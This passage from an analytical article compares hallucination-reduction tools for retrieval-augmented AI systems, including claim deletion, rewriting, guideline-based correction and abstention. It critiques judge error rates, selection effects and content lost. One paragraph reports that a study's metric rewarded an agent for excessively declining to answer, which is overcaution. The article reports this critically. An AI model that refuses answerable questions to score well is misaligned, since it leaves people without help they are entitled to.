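|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

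All three judges ranked the versions in the same order, although the gap between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance when Llama was the judge. Deletion reduced the judged rate most but also removed over a third of the text.

The measured improvement varied widely by judge. Rewriting lowered the rate by 28.4 points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. Gemma flagged nearly everything, so it could hardly register an improvement. Qwen's result is suspect because the same model had also selected which claims to repair. Llama's figures are therefore the most useful.

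Even Llama was a poor judge when compared with the human labels. People marked 740 of the untouched answers, or 80.8%, as containing a hallucination. Llama flagged about 94% of those, but also 78% of the 176 answers that people marked clean. Its Youden's J, the difference between those two rates, was about 0.16, compared with 0.24 for Qwen and 0.02 for Gemma. If Llama's error rates had stayed the same after the repairs, the 20.9-point fall in the share of answers it flagged would imply that the true hallucination rate fell by 130 points, which is impossible.

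Two explanations are likely. The judges may have caught some unsupported claims that the annotators missed. The repairs may also have led the judges to flag fewer claims wrongly, because shorter answers contain fewer claims. Deleting claims at random would probably have lowered the judged rate too, so another arm that deleted the same number at random would have shown how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ones.

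The repair step edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of these. Judged against the human labels, only about 40% of the claims that Qwen sent for repair were unsupported. If that rate held for all 3,014 claims, the deletion arm removed roughly 1,800 that annotators had accepted. No one reviewed the repaired answers by hand, so we don't know how many edits removed errors the annotators had missed and how many damaged good answers.

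The amount of text kept is also a weak guide to usefulness. One answer described a restaurant's ambience as classy and casual, and the replacement step substituted a sentence saying its menu was too scattered. The study's measure counts the new sentence as kept content.

Only 134 of the 916 answers came from question answering, the task closest to what a retrieval agent does. Most of the rest were descriptions of businesses. On the question-answering subset, Qwen's judged rate fell from 87.3% to 38.8% with deletion and to 53.0% with rewriting. The fixed threshold sent half the claims in these answers for repair, compared with about a third in summaries, so a team should set the threshold using answers like its own.

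The study's figures also leave out the answers that the detector missed, which were 203 of the 943 marked as containing a hallucination. Even a perfect repair of the other 740 would leave hallucinations in about 7.5% of the roughly 2,700 test answers.

### Correcting answers about cardiology

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had people audit a correction tool in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim with retrieved guideline passages. If a passage contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the claim and GPT-4.1-mini checked it again, up to three times. The researchers ran every question three times under each of four search settings, which gave 1,920 final answers.

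This isn't quite a test of a retrieval agent, since the first answers used no documents. The tool also didn't change claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted, so it addressed only the errors that a strict rate would include.

On the first pass, the checker flagged 606 claims. The audit found that 284 contradicted the guidelines and 235 were consistent with them and had been flagged in error. The other 87 agreed with outside sources or a different version of the guideline. A team that trusted the checker would have reported about twice as many contradictions as the audit confirmed.

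Correction reduced the number of wrong claims from 284 to 49, or about sixfold. The 49 were in 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%). The paper describes the reduction as "roughly an order of magnitude", but it compares 284 claims before correction with 32 answers after. Correction introduced 17 of the 49 wrong claims, in some cases by rewriting a correct claim.

Both counts also omit the wrong claims that the checker accepted. To estimate these errors, researchers in a cardiology study asked a physician to review 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. She found 5 wrong. After weighting, this gives an error rate of 3.2%, or about 452 of the 14,274 claims that the checker accepted.

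If those 452 reached the final answers unchanged, the tool reduced wrong claims from about 736 to 501, roughly a third. The physician's sample was small, so the reduction could plausibly be from about 19% to 62%. The share of final answers with an error would also be far higher than 1.7%, and could be over 20% if few answers contained more than one error.

Most of the errors were near misses. Of the 59 distinct errors that the physician, a co-author, confirmed, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds and only 6 were claims attributed to a guideline passage that didn't contain them. The researchers suggest adding a check that compares numbers and the strength of recommendations, which they think would have caught four of the five errors in the sample of accepted claims. An HR team could check days of leave and notice periods in the same way.

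Correction cost under two cents per final answer. Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints*, argue that many methods for fixing RAG errors give too little attention to cost. At this price, the tool's damage to correct claims would be a more serious drawback than the expense.

### The results side by side

The table includes LinkedIn's offline test, in which a new support agent replaced a basic RAG system.

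| Tool | Queries | Judge | Rate before | Rate after | Coverage or content lost | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of doubtful claims | 916 flagged RAGTruth answers | Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 36% of text | Leiden researchers |
| Rewriting of doubtful claims | The same 916 | Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 70.5% | 20% of text | Leiden researchers |
| Correction of contradicted claims | 160 cardiology questions, 12 runs each | Human audit of flagged claims | 284 wrong claims | 49 wrong claims | 36 of 160 distinct flagged claims weakened | Masimov and colleagues, who built the pipeline |
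| SAFESHIELD | 400 SQuAD questions | Not named | 18.0%, with NeMo Guardrails | 10.5% | Declines not reported | Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, who built it |
| Abstention mechanism added to an instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 items | Whether the model answered when it should have declined | 6% | 4% | No change in declines | *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, which proposes it |
| LinkedIn's full support agent | 100 past interactions | GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | Under 0.1% | Complete answers rose from 78.7% to 87.8% | LinkedIn |

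This table is a poor basis for ranking the tools because the starting rates differ mainly due to the choice of answers and judges. In the Leiden study, people had marked 80.8% of the selected answers as hallucinated, but only 34.9% of the whole test portion. Deletion lowered the rate by 26 points under Llama, which would be about 9 points if spread over all 2,700 or so answers.

The same tool can look excellent or nearly useless depending on the judge. Relative to the untouched answers, deletion cut the judged fabrication rate by 42% with Qwen as judge, 29% with Llama and 4% with Gemma. If three separate studies had reported these figures, readers would probably have attributed the differences to the tools.

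Comparisons within a study are better evidence about the tools. Because the Leiden versions started from the same answers, their results show that deletion removed more of what the judges flagged than rewriting did, but also kept less text. The decisions from SAFESHIELD's final check were clearly better when its input included the evidence. Neither result shows how much fabrication the same tool would remove from another company's agent.

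When a study doesn't count how often the agent declined to answer, the omission is harder to correct for afterwards. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes a tool layer for agents that help design genomes, reports that one of its planned measures gave the agent credit for never answering without a source, which rewarded excessive declining. The researchers amended their plan to count only the cases in which the agent presented an ungrounded fact as a result from the system. The agent could still answer from general knowledge if it labelled the answer as such.

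Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* presents a model that edits an answer using the source documents but isn't given the user's question. The model may correctly remove an unsupported claim, but it can't check whether the remaining text still answers the question.

Unaudited blog posts that claim to have nearly eliminated hallucinations usually omit several of the table's figures, particularly the judge's error rates and the number of good answers lost. The legal research vendors made similar claims before Magesh and colleagues tested their products. A company considering such a tool should ask the vendor for the missing figures, and run its own paired test if the vendor can't supply them.
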